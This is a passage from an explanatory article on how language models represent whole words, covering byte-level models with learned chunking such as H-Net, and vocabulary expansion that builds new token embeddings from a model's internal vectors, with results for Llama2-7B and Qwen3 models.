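Later models do the same with raw bytes, which removes the need for a tokenizer. One of them, the Byte Latent Transformer (2024), uses a separate model to find places where the next byte is hard to predict, and divides the text there. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) describes this reliance on a separate model as a weakness. The paper leaves the Byte Latent Transformer out of its comparisons because it was too complex to set up as a controlled baseline.

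Their model, H-Net, learns the boundaries together with everything else. A small encoder first processes the bytes from left to right. A routing module then compares the encoder's vector at each position with the one before it. With $q_t$ and $k_{t-1}$ as learned transformations of the two vectors, the boundary score is

$$p_t = \tfrac12\big(1 - \cos(q_t, k_{t-1})\big).$$

The score is 0 if the transformed vectors point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. H-Net places a boundary wherever the score is at least 0.5 and passes only the vectors at the boundaries to a large main network, normally a transformer. This resembles last-token pooling, since each of these vectors can only contain information about its own byte and those before it. As in the earlier models, a separate connection carries the detailed vectors around the main network to a decoder.

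Hwang and colleagues add a term to the training loss that favours a chosen average chunk length, because the model might otherwise keep nearly every vector or hardly any. When the boundary score is uncertain, the model also blends a chunk's result with those of previous chunks, so that a poorly placed boundary does less damage.

"Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling" compares H-Net with an ordinary transformer that uses a GPT-2 tokenizer. Both were trained on the same text with the same computation per byte, and the transformers had 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The basic H-Net performed at least as well as the transformer at both sizes. A version with two rounds of chunking did better still, overtaking the transformer after 30 billion bytes of training and matching a transformer twice its size on other tests. A version restricted to fixed six-byte chunks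 performed much worse than the others.

The basic H-Net is weaker evidence about whole words than this suggests. Its chunks averaged 4.8 bytes, about the same as the transformer's tokens at 4.6, so the main network may often have received pieces of words. Two other versions are better evidence. One used spaces and similar characters as boundaries, averaged 6.0 bytes per chunk, and performed about as well as the ordinary transformer. The version with two rounds of chunking averaged 7.0 bytes, so some of its chunks must have extended across a space or punctuation mark. That makes it the closest of these models to one that pools phrases.

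*Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) calculates that with two rounds of chunking, each with a target chunk length of three, the overall target would be about nine bytes. H-Net's chunks are shorter, which shows that the training term only nudges the model towards its target. The paper extends H-Net with adaptive rather than fixed targets.

These models are strong evidence that transformers can work with one vector per word. They don't explain what ordinary models do, because ordinary models have no pooling step that forces information into one vector. In an ordinary transformer, later positions can always attend to the separate tokens, and the training objective doesn't penalise this. Any remaining dispersion may simply result from that access.

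### Giving an ordinary model one vector per word

Vocabulary expansion, which gives a split word its own entry in the vocabulary, tests the architectural claim on a model not trained to pool. The difficulty is finding a good embedding for the new entry. Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the word's last token, using the first layer where Llama2-7B could repeat the whole word from that vector. They then converted the vector into an embedding with a transformation fitted on words already in the vocabulary.

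They refined the new embeddings by training two matrices on 20 million tokens, which took up to 30 minutes on one graphics processor. They kept all the model's original weights frozen, so its layers could not adapt to the new entries. The table shows the share of next tokens predicted correctly and includes a comparison in which each new embedding started as the average of the word's token embeddings.

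| Text | Original model | Embedding from last token's vector | Averaged embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 51.9% | 47.3% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 51.1% | 47.9% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

With the same frozen layers, accuracy stays almost unchanged when a word's single vector is one the model itself has built, but it falls when the vector is an average of embeddings, drastically so in Arabic. The layers can evidently work with a single vector for a word if the model built it, so a failure with averaged vectors may reflect the averaging instead of a limit of the architecture. These averages come from embeddings, before any attention, so they differ from the averages in the pooling test.

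The expanded model was worse than the original at predicting the words added to its vocabulary, which the overall figures don't show. When the next word in the English text was one of these, the expanded model predicted either the new token or the word's original first token in 28.4% of cases, while the original model predicted the first token in 32.2%. The expanded model seems to be better at reading a word from one vector than at producing it as one token.

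Mehta and colleagues tested the approach in more languages, where it could reduce token counts further. Qwen3's tokenizer uses about ten times as many tokens for Odia, an Indian language, as for the same content in English. Embeddings from internal vectors gave the best results in most languages with non-Latin scripts, and in several they beat the simpler methods by about 20 points. But averaged embeddings did best in languages with Latin scripts. Later training of the embeddings may have contributed to these results, as it may have in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment.

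Mehta and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing vocabulary entries for Qwen3. One selected words the model could already repeat from an internal vector, and the other selected entries by frequency, as byte-pair encoding does. In five languages whose text is split into many tokens, the first method gave a better balance between shorter token sequences and accuracy, even when both sets of entries started from averaged embeddings. This suggests that the model can more easily use a word as a single token if it already assembles that word internally.

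Their own method, FragMend, also adds parts of words that the model assembles while building the whole word, such as "Lay" in "Layla". This produced two to three times as many new entries. A part that occurs in several words can have several candidate vectors. On a reading test, taking the candidate from the earliest successful layer usually worked better than averaging all the candidates. In Gujarati, for example, it scored 55.0, compared with 50.1 for averaging, but other refinements narrowed the gap to about two points.

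Mehta and colleagues also applied FragMend to four Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. The larger models generally allowed a greater reduction in the number of tokens. The 4-billion-parameter model was an exception, possibly because it generated reasoning text that interfered with the test. The general trend is the opposite of what one would expect if larger models left words more fragmented. But larger models may also be better at following the prompt to repeat a word, so the trend doesn't necessarily mean that they assemble more words internally.
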